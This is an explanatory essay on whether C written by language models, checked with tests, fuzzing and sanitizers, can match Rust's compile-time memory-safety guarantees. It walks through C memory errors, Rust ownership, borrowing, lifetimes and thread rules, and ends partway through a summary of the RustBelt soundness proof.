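# Can C written by language models replace memory-safe languages? What Rust guarantees that testing and fuzzing do not

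## Memory errors in C and the case for letting models write it

C is a programming language from 1972 in which the programmer manages memory by hand. Much of the world's infrastructure runs on it, including operating systems, databases and network software. A program is memory-safe if no execution of it reads or writes memory it has no right to use. The C compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, mostly does not check for this, so memory safety depends on the programmer's care. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler rejects most programs that could violate memory safety.

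Language models now write a good deal of C, and other programs can test it continuously, so some programmers ask whether anyone still needs a memory-safe language. Amplifying's *C Coding Agents* found identifiable traces of coding agents in 94,083 pull requests (proposed changes) to public C repositories on GitHub in October 2026, 27.4% of the total. The real share is probably higher, because the count misses agents that work under a developer's own name.

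### How a C program misuses memory

A running program keeps its data in two main places. The stack holds each function's local variables, and their space is freed automatically when the function returns. The heap holds data that must outlive a function or whose size is not known in advance. A C programmer requests heap memory with `malloc` and gives it back with `free`. A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address. An ordinary C pointer does not record how large the object at that address is, whether it still exists, or which part of the program should free it.

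Four kinds of error matter most here:

- An out-of-bounds access is a read or write beyond either end of an object, such as the eleventh element of a ten-element array.
- A use-after-free is an access to memory through a pointer after the program has released that memory.
- A double free is a second release of the same memory, which can corrupt the heap's own records of what is in use.
- A data race happens when two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, access the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes.

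Aliasing, which means that two or more pointers lead to the same memory at the same time, makes several of these errors easy to commit and hard to see:

```c
char *name  = malloc(16);  /* ask the heap for 16 bytes */
char *other = name;        /* a second pointer to the same bytes */
free(name);                /* give the bytes back */
other[0] = 'x';            /* use-after-free */
```

The mistake is easy to see in four consecutive lines. In a real program, the `free` may be in a different file from the last line and may run only when a network connection drops at a particular moment.

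Attackers look for these errors because they can exploit them with malicious input to take control of a machine. After the `free` above, the allocator may reassign the same 16 bytes to another part of the program, which might store there the address of a function to run next. An attacker who controls what is written through the stale pointer can then choose what code runs. Invalid reads can also leak secrets. In the Heartbleed bug of 2014, the encryption library OpenSSL did not check a length field in an incoming packet and sent back that many bytes of its own memory, including secrets. Redis, a widely used database written in C, had a use-after-free that let attackers run code remotely. According to Daily Security Review's *AI Tool Uncovers Two-Year-Old Redis RCE CVE-2026-23479*, the bug was introduced in version 7.2.0 and went unnoticed for two years.

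### Undefined behaviour

All four errors are undefined behaviour, meaning that C guarantees nothing about the result and the compiler may assume they never happen. A program with one of these errors may crash or silently corrupt data. *Undefined behavior in C and C++ programs* points out that it may even give the right answer. That outcome is the worst for a tester because nothing looks wrong.

Because the compiler assumes that undefined behaviour never happens, it can delete a check meant to catch an error. Suppose a function reads a field through a pointer `p` and then checks whether `p` is null, meaning that it points to nothing. Reading through a null pointer is undefined, so the compiler may conclude that `p` cannot be null and delete the check. Turning off optimisation does not make such code correct. *Everything in C is undefined behavior* (2026), by a programmer with about 30 years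 of C and C++ experience, explains that such code can go wrong simply because the compiler is not required to handle a case that valid code never produces.

That essay gives a good example of how easily C code can run into undefined behaviour. The standard function `isxdigit` tests whether a character is a hexadecimal digit. It accepts an `int`, but programmers naturally pass it a `char`. On machines where `char` is signed, a byte above 127 becomes a negative number. A valid implementation of `isxdigit` may look up its argument in a table, and a negative index then reads memory before the table. Tests that use only plain English text will never trigger this error. The C23 standard uses the word "undefined" 283 times, and according to the essay, all nontrivial C code contains some undefined behaviour.

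### Tests, fuzzing and sanitizers

A unit test runs one small piece of a program on inputs the programmer chose and compares the result with the expected one. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for crashes. A sanitizer is a set of run-time checks that the compiler adds to a program to report memory errors on the paths it executes. AddressSanitizer is the best known. Valgrind does a similar job without recompiling the program. Fuzzing and sanitizers work best together, because many memory errors do not crash a program and a fuzzer would otherwise miss them.

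There is long experience behind the combination. antirez (2011) reported in *Redis new test engine* that fuzz tests had found almost all the bugs caught by the Redis test suite, and unit tests very few. He explained that careful programmers seldom make trivial errors, so the remaining bugs come from interactions nobody thought of. *A new breed of analyzers*, a blog post by a developer of the file-transfer tool curl, describes how successive tools found more problems. Compilers began to warn about more mistakes in the early 2000s, code analysers then found more, and fuzzing in the mid-2010s revealed many problems the project had not known about. Now a newer generation of analysers is reporting further faults, with remarkably few false alarms.

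This progression can be seen as good news, since the C has fewer faults at each step. But at each step, the developers had code that passed every check they knew of and still contained faults.

### The argument for C

Stephen Ramsay made the plainest version of the argument in December 2025. He observes that programming languages exist for human convenience. In vibe coding, a model writes a program and the user accepts the code more or less unread. If no human will write or read the code, Ramsay asks, "Why not have it just write C? Or hell, why not x86 assembly?" (quoted in Conffab's *If You're Going to Vibe Code, Why Not Do It in C?*, 2025).

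Ramsay is right that much of what separates a modern language from C spares people effort. But Rust's compile-time checks are notorious for making people work harder, and their purpose is to report errors to whoever wrote the code. jillesvangurp, a commenter in an online discussion of Ramsay's post, made this objection. Coding tools work better when their automatic feedback covers correctness and safety, and a C compiler gives little feedback on either.

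Letting models write code also weakens some arguments for choosing C. *Why I Use C When I Believe in Memory Safety* (Howard, 2023) defends C because it was the only language Howard liked to write and the one in which Howard was most productive. Those reasons lose most of their force when a model writes the code. So does the complaint that Rust is hard. Armin Ronacher's *Fast and Hard Code* notes that friction which mattered to humans often does not matter to agents, and that people who might never have chosen Rust before are now shipping it. Zig, a newer language in which programmers also manage memory by hand, is gaining users in the same way.

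Rochus Keller goes further than Ramsay. Keller, in *Why Rust solves a Problem we no longer have*, an essay of January 2026, compares the borrow checker, the part of the Rust compiler that polices access to memory, to seatbelts for a brain that forgets who owns a pointer. An AI, Keller writes, does not forget. Keller would have models write formal specifications, precise mathematical statements of what a system must and must not do, and would generate the C from those:

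1. A person describes the goal in ordinary language.
2. A model turns it into Event-B, a notation that describes a system as a set of states, the events that change them, and the conditions that must always hold.
3. A second model paraphrases the specification back into plain language, and the person checks it against the original intent.
4. Rodin, a proof tool for Event-B, tries to prove that no event can break the conditions. Where a proof fails, the model corrects the specification and tries again.
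5. Once every proof succeeds, a translator produces C, which nobody reads.

Keller's main evidence is the driverless Line 14 of the Paris metro. Engineers there wrote over 110,000 lines in B, the predecessor of Event-B, and generated 86,000 lines of code from them. According to industry reports, no bugs were found after the proofs were complete. The result is impressive, but the reports come from the tool's vendor and the metro's operator. People also did the proving, and the generated code was Ada, which has far more built-in checks than C. The essay's own example, a traffic light that must never show green in both directions, illustrates the method but doesn't test it, because the model response is simulated, as Keller acknowledges.

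This argument against Rust does not support the idea that tests are enough. Keller trusts the C because a proof covers every state of the model behind it. The memory safety of that C depends on a trusted base, the set of things that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, which here includes the translator, the C compiler and the specification. Keller makes a related complaint about Rust, where code that touches hardware needs `unsafe` blocks, in which the programmer is responsible for ensuring what the compiler cannot check.

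The claim that an AI does not forget is weaker. *Local Reasoning for Global Properties* (Tratt, 2026) finds that models often write excellent individual functions but struggle where the code needs an understanding of the whole program. Telling whether a piece of memory is still live very often takes that understanding. Tratt allows that models may soon overcome this, and also sees little evidence that the choice of language makes a profound difference to reliability.

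### A C programmer's experience

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and writes as antirez, has defended C since before models were good at writing it, and has used them on serious C code. *The Enduring Simplicity of C* (2025), a blogger's summary of one of his videos, gives his reasons. Rust makes some common data structures, such as a doubly linked list, much harder to build. It also compiles slowly and encourages long chains of dependencies. C's risks are manageable with good practice and Valgrind. Models, as of 2025, also reasoned about C better than about Rust, because C is simple and there is so much C code to learn from.

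In May 2026 Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez) described spending four months building a new array type for Redis with language models. He spent the first month on a written specification. Models then wrote the code and extensive tests under constant review. Although everything worked, he read all the code line by line, found many small inefficiencies and design errors, and rewrote many modules before stress testing. He concluded that high-quality systems programming still requires the programmer to be fully involved.

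Two months later, in July, antirez had changed his tone. He wrote that reading model-written code line by line had become mostly pointless, and that newer models would catch far more errors and subtle race conditions in a pending Redis change than his own review would. He would still do the review out of respect for users, but he thought the time would be better spent on design and testing. Models have extended testing too. In June he described an agent that built a large application on the new array type, set up a production environment around it, and simulated days of use by many people.

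This is a strong practical case from someone who would lose a lot if Redis broke. It claims less than the slogan that tests have replaced the borrow checker. The June post acknowledges that tests can run every line of a program without covering every state it can reach, and it expresses the hope that automatic testing may "partially compensate" for the lower quality of code that models write quickly.

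### The argument for keeping compile-time checks

Niko Matsakis, a long-time designer of Rust, set out the opposing view in October 2026 in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, and was open about having an interest in the answer. Matsakis (2026) starts from Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Matsakis finds that the gap between passing tests and being correct is wider for code written by agents than for code written by people. The first few tests look fine, then the next one fails in a way that makes no sense, and it turns out that the agent had misunderstood the logic from the start. A type system, the rules by which a compiler accepts or rejects a program, keeps the agent from straying as far.

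Matsakis does not think this is sufficient, because types can exclude certain bugs but cannot show that a program does what its author wanted. Matsakis sees only some truth in the claim by Greg Brockman of OpenAI that Rust is perfect for agents because code that compiles is roughly correct. *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (Matsakis, 2026) proposes a supplement for questions that no tool can settle, such as whether a set of tests is enough to show that a requirement holds. The agent must file its reasoning together with the inputs it relied on. An automatic check fails whenever those inputs change, which forces the agent to reconsider, and other agents can reread old reasoning for mistakes. Matsakis is also enthusiastic about proof tools.

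Keller and Matsakis both want machine-checked statements about what a program does, but they disagree about whether to keep a language-level guarantee underneath. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes universal properties, such as memory safety, which every program should have, from properties that belong to a single program, such as the rule that each voter votes once. A language can enforce a universal property for every program its compiler accepts, without a new specification each time, but someone has to specify the rule about voters.

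Keller's traffic light is a rule of that sort, so Rust does not enforce it by default. A critic on Hacker News pointed out that a Rust programmer can still get the compiler's help by defining a type whose only possible values are the permitted combinations of lights. Keller, posting there as Rochus, agreed that ordinary programming could solve the example, but returned to the larger question of why a model should produce something invented mostly to overcome human weakness. For memory errors, the answer depends on whether models share that weakness.

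### Three claims inside the argument

The case for model-written C with heavy testing combines three claims that can fail separately.

The most basic claim in the case for letting models write C is that they make few memory errors. Accounts from practice suggest this but don't measure it. In *Testing AI For C Programming*, Hooper (2026) timed the same C tasks with and without an agent, and in one case the agent cut four hours to thirty minutes, including review. But Hooper measured time, not errors, and still rated the agents below great programmers. A count of errors across many generated programs would be better evidence, though the amount of code matters as much as the error rate. At a hypothetical rate of one exploitable memory error per 100,000 lines, a developer who accepts 5,000 lines a day would add one every twenty working days on average.

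A separate claim is that tests, fuzzing and sanitizers remove whatever errors remain. C programs that people have tested hard for years are the natural place to check it. *Everything in C is undefined behavior* describes pointing a model at OpenBSD, an operating system known for its careful code, and then sending the project a patch for an out-of-bounds write. This is one anecdote, and it supports both sides, since the error had survived until then but a model was able to find it.

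The most ambitious claim is that testing model-written C is equivalent to a compile-time guarantee. Taken literally, this is a claim about every input and every order in which threads can run, while a test covers only the runs it performs. A program that passes its tests may well have no memory errors, but the tests do not prove it. A looser claim is that model-written C need only have about as few exploitable errors in practice as Rust does. This is harder to dismiss, because real Rust programs contain `unsafe` code and depend on a compiler that can have bugs.

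## What the Rust compiler checks: ownership, borrowing and lifetimes

Rust's guarantee covers safe Rust, the language without the keyword `unsafe`. The compiler checks the source code against a fixed set of rules and refuses to build a program that breaks one. The rules determine which part of the program releases each piece of memory, which parts may read or change it before then, and how long each pointer to it stays usable. A C programmer has to work these things out and then remember them or write them in comments.

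### One owner for every value

The Rust Project's *What Is Ownership?*, a chapter of the official Rust textbook, starts from three rules:

- Every value has an owner.
- A value never has more than one owner at a time.
- When the owner goes out of scope, Rust releases the value.

The owner is usually a variable, and its scope is the code in which it exists, normally up to the closing brace of its block. The compiler inserts code to release the memory at the end of that scope, so the programmer does not need to call `free`. Languages such as Java and Python use a garbage collector, which finds and releases unused memory while the program runs. Rust does not need one, and its ownership rules add no run-time overhead because the compiler checks them during compilation.

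The limit of one owner matters as soon as a program copies a pointer:

```rust
let s1 = String::from("hello");
let s2 = s1;         // ownership moves to s2
println!("{s1}");    // rejected: s1 no longer owns the text
```

A `String` keeps three numbers on the stack: the address of its text on the heap, the length of the text, and the amount of heap memory reserved. The second line copies those three numbers but not the text, so both variables hold the same address. If both freed that memory at the closing brace, they would cause a double free. Rust therefore treats the assignment as a move, which makes `s2` the owner, and the compiler rejects any later use of `s1`.

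Passing a value to a function moves it too. Rust's nearest equivalent of `free` is a library function called `drop`, whose body is empty. `drop` takes ownership of its argument, which goes out of scope when the function ends, and Rust then releases it. Using a value after dropping it is therefore a use after a move, which the compiler rejects.

The check covers every path through the code. If a program moves a value in one branch of an `if`, the compiler treats the value as moved after the `if`, even when that branch rarely runs.

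A programmer who wants a second copy of the text calls `clone`, which copies the heap data as well. Rust copies integers and other simple values that own no heap memory instead of moving them, so both variables stay usable.

### Borrowing, and the rule against changing shared data

Programs would be awkward to write if values could only be moved. *References and Borrowing*, from Brown University's interactive edition of the same textbook, gives the example of a function `greet` that prints a greeting from two strings. If the caller passes the strings themselves, `greet` becomes their owner and frees them when it returns, so the caller can't use them again. `greet` could return the strings to the caller, but that is clumsy, so the caller passes references instead. A reference is a pointer that does not own what it points to, and creating one is called borrowing.

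A shared reference, written `&T` for a value of type `T`, allows reading only, and any number of them may exist at once. An exclusive reference, written `&mut T`, also allows writing. While it is in use, the program may not access the value any other way, even through the variable that owns it.

Both kinds of reference follow from one principle, which Brown University puts as "data should never be aliased and mutated at the same time". Aliasing is harmless by itself, and so is changing data, but it is dangerous for one part of a program to change data that another part is still relying on. It might release the memory or change a length that the other part has already checked. If the two parts are threads, one might access the data while the other is still writing it.

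Brown's textbook describes the borrow checker as tracking three permissions on each variable: to read the data, to write it, and to own it, meaning to move or release it. A shared reference removes the write and own permissions from the variable it borrows from, and an exclusive reference removes all three. The variable gets them back after the reference's last use. These permissions exist only in the compiler, not in the running program.

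### A growable array in C and in Rust

The rule may seem stricter than necessary, since plenty of C code changes shared data and works. A growable array shows what can go wrong. The array below starts with room for eight numbers and doubles its space whenever it is full. (Real code would also check whether `realloc` had failed.)

```c
struct ints { int *data; size_t len, cap; };   /* cap starts at 8 */

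void push(struct ints *a, int x) {
    if (a->len == a->cap) {                    /* full: get a bigger block */
        a->cap *= 2;
        a->data = realloc(a->data, a->cap * sizeof(int));
    }
    a->data[a->len++] = x;
}

/* elsewhere */
int *first = &readings.data[0];
push(&readings, 4);
printf("%d\n", *first);
```

Suppose the array holds three elements and has room for a fourth. `push` writes the new element there without moving the others, so `first` is still valid and the program prints the right number. A test of this code passes, and AddressSanitizer reports nothing because this run contains no error.

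Now suppose it holds eight. `push` calls `realloc` to get a block twice as large. If `realloc` can extend the existing block, the program appears to work. Otherwise, `realloc` copies the numbers to a new block and frees the old one, but `first` still holds the old address. The last line is then a use-after-free, though it may print the right number if nothing has overwritten the old block.

If a program fills the array one element at a time, the array is full only at lengths 8, 16, 32, 64 and so on. Four of the lengths from 1 to 100 trigger the reallocation, and a test suite that tried lengths 1, 3, 10 and 100 would miss all of them. A fuzzer that varied the length would find this bug quickly, but it would probably take longer if `push` ran only inside a function that handles a rare event.

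Rust's own growable array is called a vector, or `Vec`. It works in the same way: it too moves to a larger block only when it runs out of reserved space, as the Rust Project documents. Here is the same mistake:

```rust
fn main() {
    let mut readings = Vec::with_capacity(8);
    readings.extend([1, 2, 3]);
    let first = &readings[0];
    readings.push(4);
    println!("{first}");
}
```

The compiler refuses to build it:

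```
error[E0502]: cannot borrow `readings` as mutable because it is also borrowed as immutable
  |
4 |     let first = &readings[0];
  |                  -------- immutable borrow occurs here
5 |     readings.push(4);
  |     ^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^ mutable borrow occurs here
6 |     println!("{first}");
  |               ------- immutable borrow later used here
```

"Immutable" here means shared, and "mutable" means exclusive. Line 4 creates a shared reference into the vector. Line 5 needs an exclusive reference because `push` changes the vector. Line 6 uses the shared reference again, so that reference is still live on line 5, and the code breaks the rule against changing data while something else points to it.

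The compiler rejects this program even though it would run correctly, since the vector has three elements and room for eight. The borrow checker does not consider lengths or capacities. It rejects the code because `push` could move the elements in some run, and no test has to trigger the move for the checker to catch it. The Rust Project's *Storing Lists of Values with Vectors* presents nearly the same program and gives the same reason, that a reference to the first element could end up pointing to freed memory.

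An easy fix is to copy the number out with `let first = readings[0];` or to create the reference after the `push`. Both fixes also work in C, but a C compiler does not require either.

The same bug can occur in loops. Brown University's *Storing Lists of Values with Vectors* gives an example of a loop meant to turn `[1, 2]` into `[1, 2, 1, 2]` by appending each element to the end of the vector. The loop keeps a pointer to its place in the vector, and the first append can leave that pointer dangling, or pointing at memory the program has already released. The compiler gives the same error, E0502.

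### Lifetimes

A pointer can also dangle because the data simply goes out of scope:

```rust
let p;
{
    let n = 5;
    p = &n;
}                    // n goes out of scope here
println!("{p}");     // rejected: n does not live long enough
```

C compilers accept the equivalent code, at most with a warning. The Rust compiler compares the lifetime of the reference `p`, which runs from its creation to its last use, with the part of the program in which `n` exists. It rejects the code because a reference must not outlive its data, and `p` outlives `n`.

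A reference's lifetime can differ between paths through a program. In an example from Brown University, a function capitalises the first character in a vector. It takes a reference to that character and tests whether it is a lower-case letter. If it is, the function uses the reference once more, so the vector stays read-only until then. Otherwise, the function never uses the reference again, and the vector becomes writable immediately.

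### What a function's signature records

All of these examples fit inside one function, where the compiler can compare every line with every other. Real memory errors often span several functions, perhaps in different files by different programmers. Rust handles them through signatures. A function's signature is its first line, which lists the types of its arguments and its result. In Rust those types also record who owns what:

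| In the signature | What it means for the caller |
|---|---|
| takes `Vec<i32>` | The caller gives the vector away and cannot use it again. |
| takes `&Vec<i32>` | The function may read the vector but may not grow it or release it. |
| takes `&mut Vec<i32>` | The function may change or grow it, so the caller may hold no other live reference into it. |
| returns `Vec<i32>` | The caller becomes the owner, and Rust releases the vector when the caller's variable goes out of scope. |
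| returns `&'a i32` | The result borrows from whichever arguments carry the label `'a`, and the caller must keep those intact while using it. |

The labels in the last row are lifetime parameters. Programmers can usually leave them out, since a function with only one reference among its arguments can only be returning something borrowed from that one, or something that lasts for the whole program. With two reference arguments, the compiler insists on labels:

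```rust
fn longer<'t>(left: &'t str, right: &'t str) -> &'t str {
    if left.len() > right.len() { left } else { right }
}
```

`&str` is a reference to text. The label `'t` appears on both arguments and on the result, so the result is usable only while both arguments are still valid. The compiler then makes two separate checks. It checks the body of `longer` against the signature, and would reject a body that returned a reference to one of the function's own local variables. It also checks each call against the signature, without looking at the body at all:

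```rust
let outer = String::from("a long string");
let result;
{
    let inner = String::from("short");
    result = longer(&outer, &inner);
}                        // inner goes out of scope here
println!("{result}");    // rejected
```

`result` points into `outer`, which still exists, so this program would run safely. Brown University's *Validating References with Lifetimes* uses a similar call to show that the compiler rejects it anyway, because the signature allows the result to come from either argument. If someone later made the inner text longer, the program would read released memory.

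Suppose instead that the function always returned `left`. The programmer could then drop the label from `right`, and the call above would compile. If someone later changed the body to return `right` in some cases, the body would no longer match the signature. Once the programmer updated the signature to match, the compiler would reject every call in the program that the change had made dangerous.

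The compiler also protects callers that a function's author has never seen. Brown University's *Fixing Ownership Errors* describes a function that receives a shared reference to a list of names and tries to append "Esq." to the list. The function looks correct on its own, but a caller might hold a reference to the first name, and the append could move the list in memory, leaving that reference invalid. The compiler rejects the function because a shared reference doesn't allow it to change the list.

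C signatures have no place for this information. Two functions that C programs commonly use have declarations of exactly the same form:

```c
char *strdup(const char *s);
char *getenv(const char *name);
```

`strdup` makes a new copy of a string on the heap, and the caller must free it. `getenv` looks up a setting in the program's environment and returns a pointer to memory that the caller must not free and that a later call may overwrite. A programmer learns the difference from the manual. The word `const` does not help, since it only forbids writing through that one pointer, and the program can still change or free the memory through other pointers. In Rust, a function like `strdup` returns a `String`, which the caller owns. The standard library's `std::env::var` also returns a `String`, a copy of the setting, so the caller can treat both results the same way.

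A C compiler would therefore have to examine the whole program at once to rule out these errors, and so would a person or model reviewing the code. This matters for model-written C because Tratt found that models struggle to reason about whole programs. Rust's signatures split the whole-program check into many small ones, each covering one function or one call, and a compiler can run all of them every time the code changes.

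### Threads

A program with several threads has far too many possible orderings to test, and two threads may collide only when one pauses at a particular instruction. corrode's *Rust Prevents Data Races, Not Race Conditions* gives the example of two threads that each add 1 to the same counter. Equivalent code compiles in many languages, and the result depends on timing. Rust rejects it because each thread needs an exclusive reference to the counter, and only one can exist at a time.

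To share the counter in a way the compiler accepts, a programmer puts it inside a `Mutex`, a lock that only one thread can hold at a time. The program can reach the counter only by taking the lock. In C, a lock and the data it protects are separate variables, and often only a comment connects them.

Some types are safe to use within one thread but not across several, and Rust marks the difference with two labels. According to the Rust Project's *Send and Sync*, a type is `Send` if its values can safely be moved to another thread, and `Sync` if several threads can safely share a value by reference. The compiler assigns the labels automatically. A type composed entirely of `Send` parts is `Send`, and likewise for `Sync`. Almost all types have both. The signature of the function that starts a new thread requires everything passed to it to be `Send`, so the compiler enforces thread safety with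 the same signature check as before.

The type `Rc`, for example, has neither label. It is a pointer that lets several parts of a program share ownership of a value. It keeps a count of the pointers to the value and releases the value when the count reaches zero. Suppose that two threads could each hold one of these pointers and that both copied theirs at the same moment. Each thread might read a count of 2 and write back 3, leaving four pointers with a count of 3. After three of them had gone, Rust would release the value while the fourth still pointed to it.

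Here a data race causes a use-after-free, so a language cannot guarantee memory safety without accounting for threads. A data race can also cause an out-of-bounds read. If one thread reads a vector's address and length while another is replacing both, the first may get the new address with the old length and read past the end. The compiler prevents the `Rc` error by rejecting code that passes an `Rc` to another thread. Programmers use `Arc` instead, which updates its count in a single step that other threads cannot interrupt.

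ThreadSanitizer detects data races in C and C++ programs at run time, but corrode notes that such detectors catch only races that execute during a test.

### Bounds and panics

The compiler usually cannot tell whether an index is within an array, because the index may come from a file or a user, so Rust checks most indexes while the program runs. In an example from the Rust Project, a program tries to read element 100 of a five-element vector. The ordinary notation `v[100]` makes the program panic, which is Rust's term for a controlled stop. The program prints a message and, by default, releases what the current thread owns and ends that thread. `v.get(100)` instead returns `None`, and the programmer must write code to handle that case.

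A panic prevents the bad read or write, but an attacker who can trigger one may still be able to interrupt a service. Safe Rust code with the same unchecked length field as Heartbleed would have panicked when it tried to read past the end of its buffer.

However, the bounds check applies to the whole buffer, not just the part the programmer meant to use. A Rust server that reused one large buffer for every packet could still send a visitor data left over from someone else's message without reading out of bounds.

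### What Rust does not guarantee

That server would be memory-safe but still wrong. The Rust Project's *Behavior not considered unsafe* lists problems that can occur in safe code, including deadlocks, leaks of memory and other resources, arithmetic overflow, and logic errors that lead to panics, wrong results or programs that never finish.

A deadlock occurs when threads wait forever for each other or for themselves. A Rust thread that locks a `Mutex` it already holds will hang, and the compiler gives no warning. Rust programs can also leak memory, because two `Rc` pointers can keep each other's counts above zero so that neither value is ever released. A leak wastes memory but doesn't give any part of the program access to memory it has no right to use. Overflow occurs when a sum is too large for its type. A Rust program may then panic or wrap around to a wrong number, depending on how the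 programmer built it. If the program uses that number as an index, the bounds check still applies. In C, signed integer overflow is undefined behaviour.

The compiler also does not catch timing errors. In one of corrode's examples, two threads each try to withdraw $100 from a bank account that holds $100. Each thread locks the balance to check that it is large enough, releases the lock, and then locks it again to withdraw the money. Both checks can succeed before either withdrawal, and the account can end at minus $100. This is not a data race, because every access happens under the lock. In another example, four threads each add 1 to a shared counter 100,000 times, but they read and write the counter in separate steps. Two runs ended at 305,352 and 168,582 instead of 400,000.

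The Rust Project's *Data Races and Race Conditions* argues that no language can prevent general race conditions when the operating system decides which thread runs next, and that they can break memory safety only in combination with `unsafe` code. In safe code, if a race condition produces an out-of-bounds index, the bounds check fails and causes a panic.

Programmers therefore need tests in Rust as much as in C for everything specific to their program. Rust rules out one class of error that the tests would otherwise have to find.

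### Safe programs that the compiler rejects

The compiler is cautious, so it rejects some programs that would never misuse memory. The usual example, and one of antirez's complaints about Rust, is the doubly linked list. Each item in the list, called a node, points to both the next node and the previous one, so a program can move through the list in either direction and remove a node without searching for its neighbours. In C, the assignments `a->next = b; b->prev = a;` join two nodes. This is safe as long as the program frees each node once and stops using it afterwards.

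A direct translation into Rust might use `Box`, a pointer that owns a value on the heap. `Option` means that the pointer may be absent:

```rust
struct Node {
    value: i32,
    prev: Option<Box<Node>>,
    next: Option<Box<Node>>,
}

let mut a = Box::new(Node { value: 1, prev: None, next: None });
let mut b = Box::new(Node { value: 2, prev: None, next: None });
a.next = Some(b);    // b moves into a
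b.prev = Some(a);    // rejected: b has already moved
```

Adjacent nodes in a doubly linked list would have to own each other, which the ownership rules forbid. As cglab.ca's *The Double Singly-Linked List* puts it, "no node strictly owns any other node". Ordinary references don't help either, because a shared reference to a node blocks any change to that node while the reference is in use. A program could not insert anything into a list linked by such references.

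Rust programmers have several ways around this, each with a cost:

- They can combine `Rc` with `RefCell`, a wrapper that applies the borrowing rules at run time and panics if the program breaks them. A linked-list tutorial from rust-unofficial jokes that this turns Rust into a verbose garbage-collected language "that can't collect cycles".
- They can keep the nodes in a vector and use positions in the vector as links. An outdated position can then lead to the wrong node, which is a logic error, but never outside the vector.
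- They can split the list in two at the current position, with one half running left and the other right, as cglab.ca does. Each node then has a single owner, but the program can only work at the split.
- They can write the list with `unsafe` code behind a safe interface, as Rust's standard library does. The compiler no longer checks the links, and the guarantee then depends on the author of that code.

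Smaller false alarms are more common in daily work. Brown University shows that the checker treats all the elements of an array as one place, so it rejects code that changes element 1 while reading element 2. The library function `split_at_mut` solves this by dividing the array into two parts that a program can borrow separately. Checking by signature causes another false alarm. A program may change the second half of a pair while borrowing the first, but the compiler rejects the program if a small function, `get_first`, does the borrowing. The signature of `get_first` records only that the result borrows from the pair, so the compiler treats the whole pair as borrowed.

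Any checker that never accepts an unsafe program has to reject some safe ones, but a better checker can reject fewer. Rust's original borrow checker was very limited, and the project phased it out in 2019 in favour of the current one. In August 2026 the project enabled a successor, Polonius Alpha, in its nightly test builds. In *Enabling the next iteration of the borrow checker on nightly*, Huey (2026) expected it to reach the stable version within a few months.

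Polonius accepts, for example, a function that looks up an entry in a table, returns a reference to it if it exists, and otherwise adds a new entry. The current checker rejects that function because it treats the table as still borrowed when the entry is missing, even though there is then no reference to return. The doubly linked list will still need one of the workarounds. Relaxing the rules also risks accepting unsafe programs, and the Rust Project's plan for 2026 included fixing a known error of that kind in Polonius before its release.

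## The proof that safe Rust is memory-safe, and what it assumes

The Rust compiler rejects the faulty examples above, but some unusual combination of moves, borrows and threads might satisfy all the rules and still read freed memory. Ruling that out requires proving a theorem about the rules themselves.

### What a soundness theorem says

A set of rules is sound if every program it accepts has the promised property. For Rust, the promise is:

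> If the rules accept a program, it never performs an operation with undefined behaviour, on any input or in any order in which its threads can run.

Tests can rarely cover every possible input. A function that takes two 64-bit integers has 2^128 of them, so even a billion test runs leave almost all untried.

A proof can cover every input because it goes through the language's rules instead of individual inputs. Researchers first define an abstract machine, which specifies each step a running program can take. It has no step for an operation such as reading freed memory, so a program that attempts one gets stuck. The usual proof has two halves. Progress means that a program in a well-typed state, one that fits the type rules, has either finished or can take another step. Preservation means that each step leaves the program in a well-typed state. Together they show that a program that starts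 in a well-typed state never gets stuck, however long it runs.

This method assumes that every part of the program obeys one fixed list of rules. Jung, Jourdan and colleagues (2018) explained in *RustBelt* that it fails for Rust because Rust programs mix checked code with unsafe code that the compiler cannot fully check.

### What the keyword `unsafe` permits

Cook, Delmas and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, list five operations that Rust allows only in unsafe code:

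- reading or writing through a raw pointer, which behaves like a C pointer and which the borrow checker does not track
- calling a function that its author has marked `unsafe`
- using a global variable that the program can change
- implementing an unsafe trait, for example declaring by hand that a type is `Send`
- reading a field of a union, which stores values of different types in the same bytes

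Everything else still applies. Ordinary references inside an `unsafe` block must satisfy the borrow checker, and the compiler still checks types and lifetimes.

Some code needs these operations. A `Mutex` has to change data that several threads share, which the ordinary rules forbid. Programmers also use `unsafe` for speed. For instance, the library function `get_unchecked` reads an array element without a bounds check. It is marked `unsafe`, and its caller must make sure the index is in range.

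Most programmers never see such conditions, because library authors wrap unsafe code in safe functions. The author of a safe wrapper takes on a larger duty: no safe caller may be able to cause undefined behaviour, whatever arguments it passes and in whatever order it makes its calls. Here is part of a growable array like the one in the previous section:

```rust
pub struct Ints { data: *mut i32, len: usize, cap: usize }

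impl Ints {
    pub fn get(&self, i: usize) -> Option<i32> {
        if i < self.len {
            Some(unsafe { *self.data.add(i) })
        } else {
            None
        }
    }
}
```

`get` checks the index, but the check is useless if `len` is wrong. The code is safe only if `data` always points to at least `len` valid numbers, and the compiler does not know about that condition. Suppose a colleague adds this function to the same module:

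```rust
    pub fn set_len(&mut self, n: usize) { self.len = n; }
```

It contains no `unsafe` and it compiles. A safe caller could now set the length to a million and read whatever lies beyond the array. The bad read happens in the `unsafe` block, but the mistake is in `set_len`, so a reviewer has to read the whole module and not just the marked lines. (The standard `Vec` also has a `set_len`, and its authors marked it `unsafe` for this reason.)

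The review can stop at the edge of the module, because the fields are private and code elsewhere cannot change them. In *Tree Borrows*, Villani, Hostert and colleagues (2025) explain that millions of lines of code can use `Vec` without worrying about safety, and only the few thousand lines that implement it need extra scrutiny. A C library can also hide its fields, but its callers can still free the array twice or keep a pointer into it after it grows, so a reviewer has to check the callers too.

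### RustBelt

RustBelt defines this informal duty precisely enough that a person can prove it has been met. It introduces λRust, a small language close to the simplified form into which the Rust compiler translates a program before generating machine code. λRust has ownership, borrowing, lifetimes and threads.

They then defined each type's meaning as a statement about memory in Iris, a separation logic. In this logic, a statement about some memory also implies ownership of it, so two threads cannot both fully own the same bytes. An owned pointer to an integer means roughly "this address holds an integer, and I alone may use it". A shared reference has a separate meaning, which can differ from type to type because some types allow changes through a shared reference.

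A function counts as safe if it never gets stuck when its arguments fit the meanings of their types, and if its result fits too. It doesn't matter whether the function's body contains unsafe code. The proof has three parts:

1. Every typing rule of λRust is correct under these meanings, so any code the rules accept is safe in this sense.
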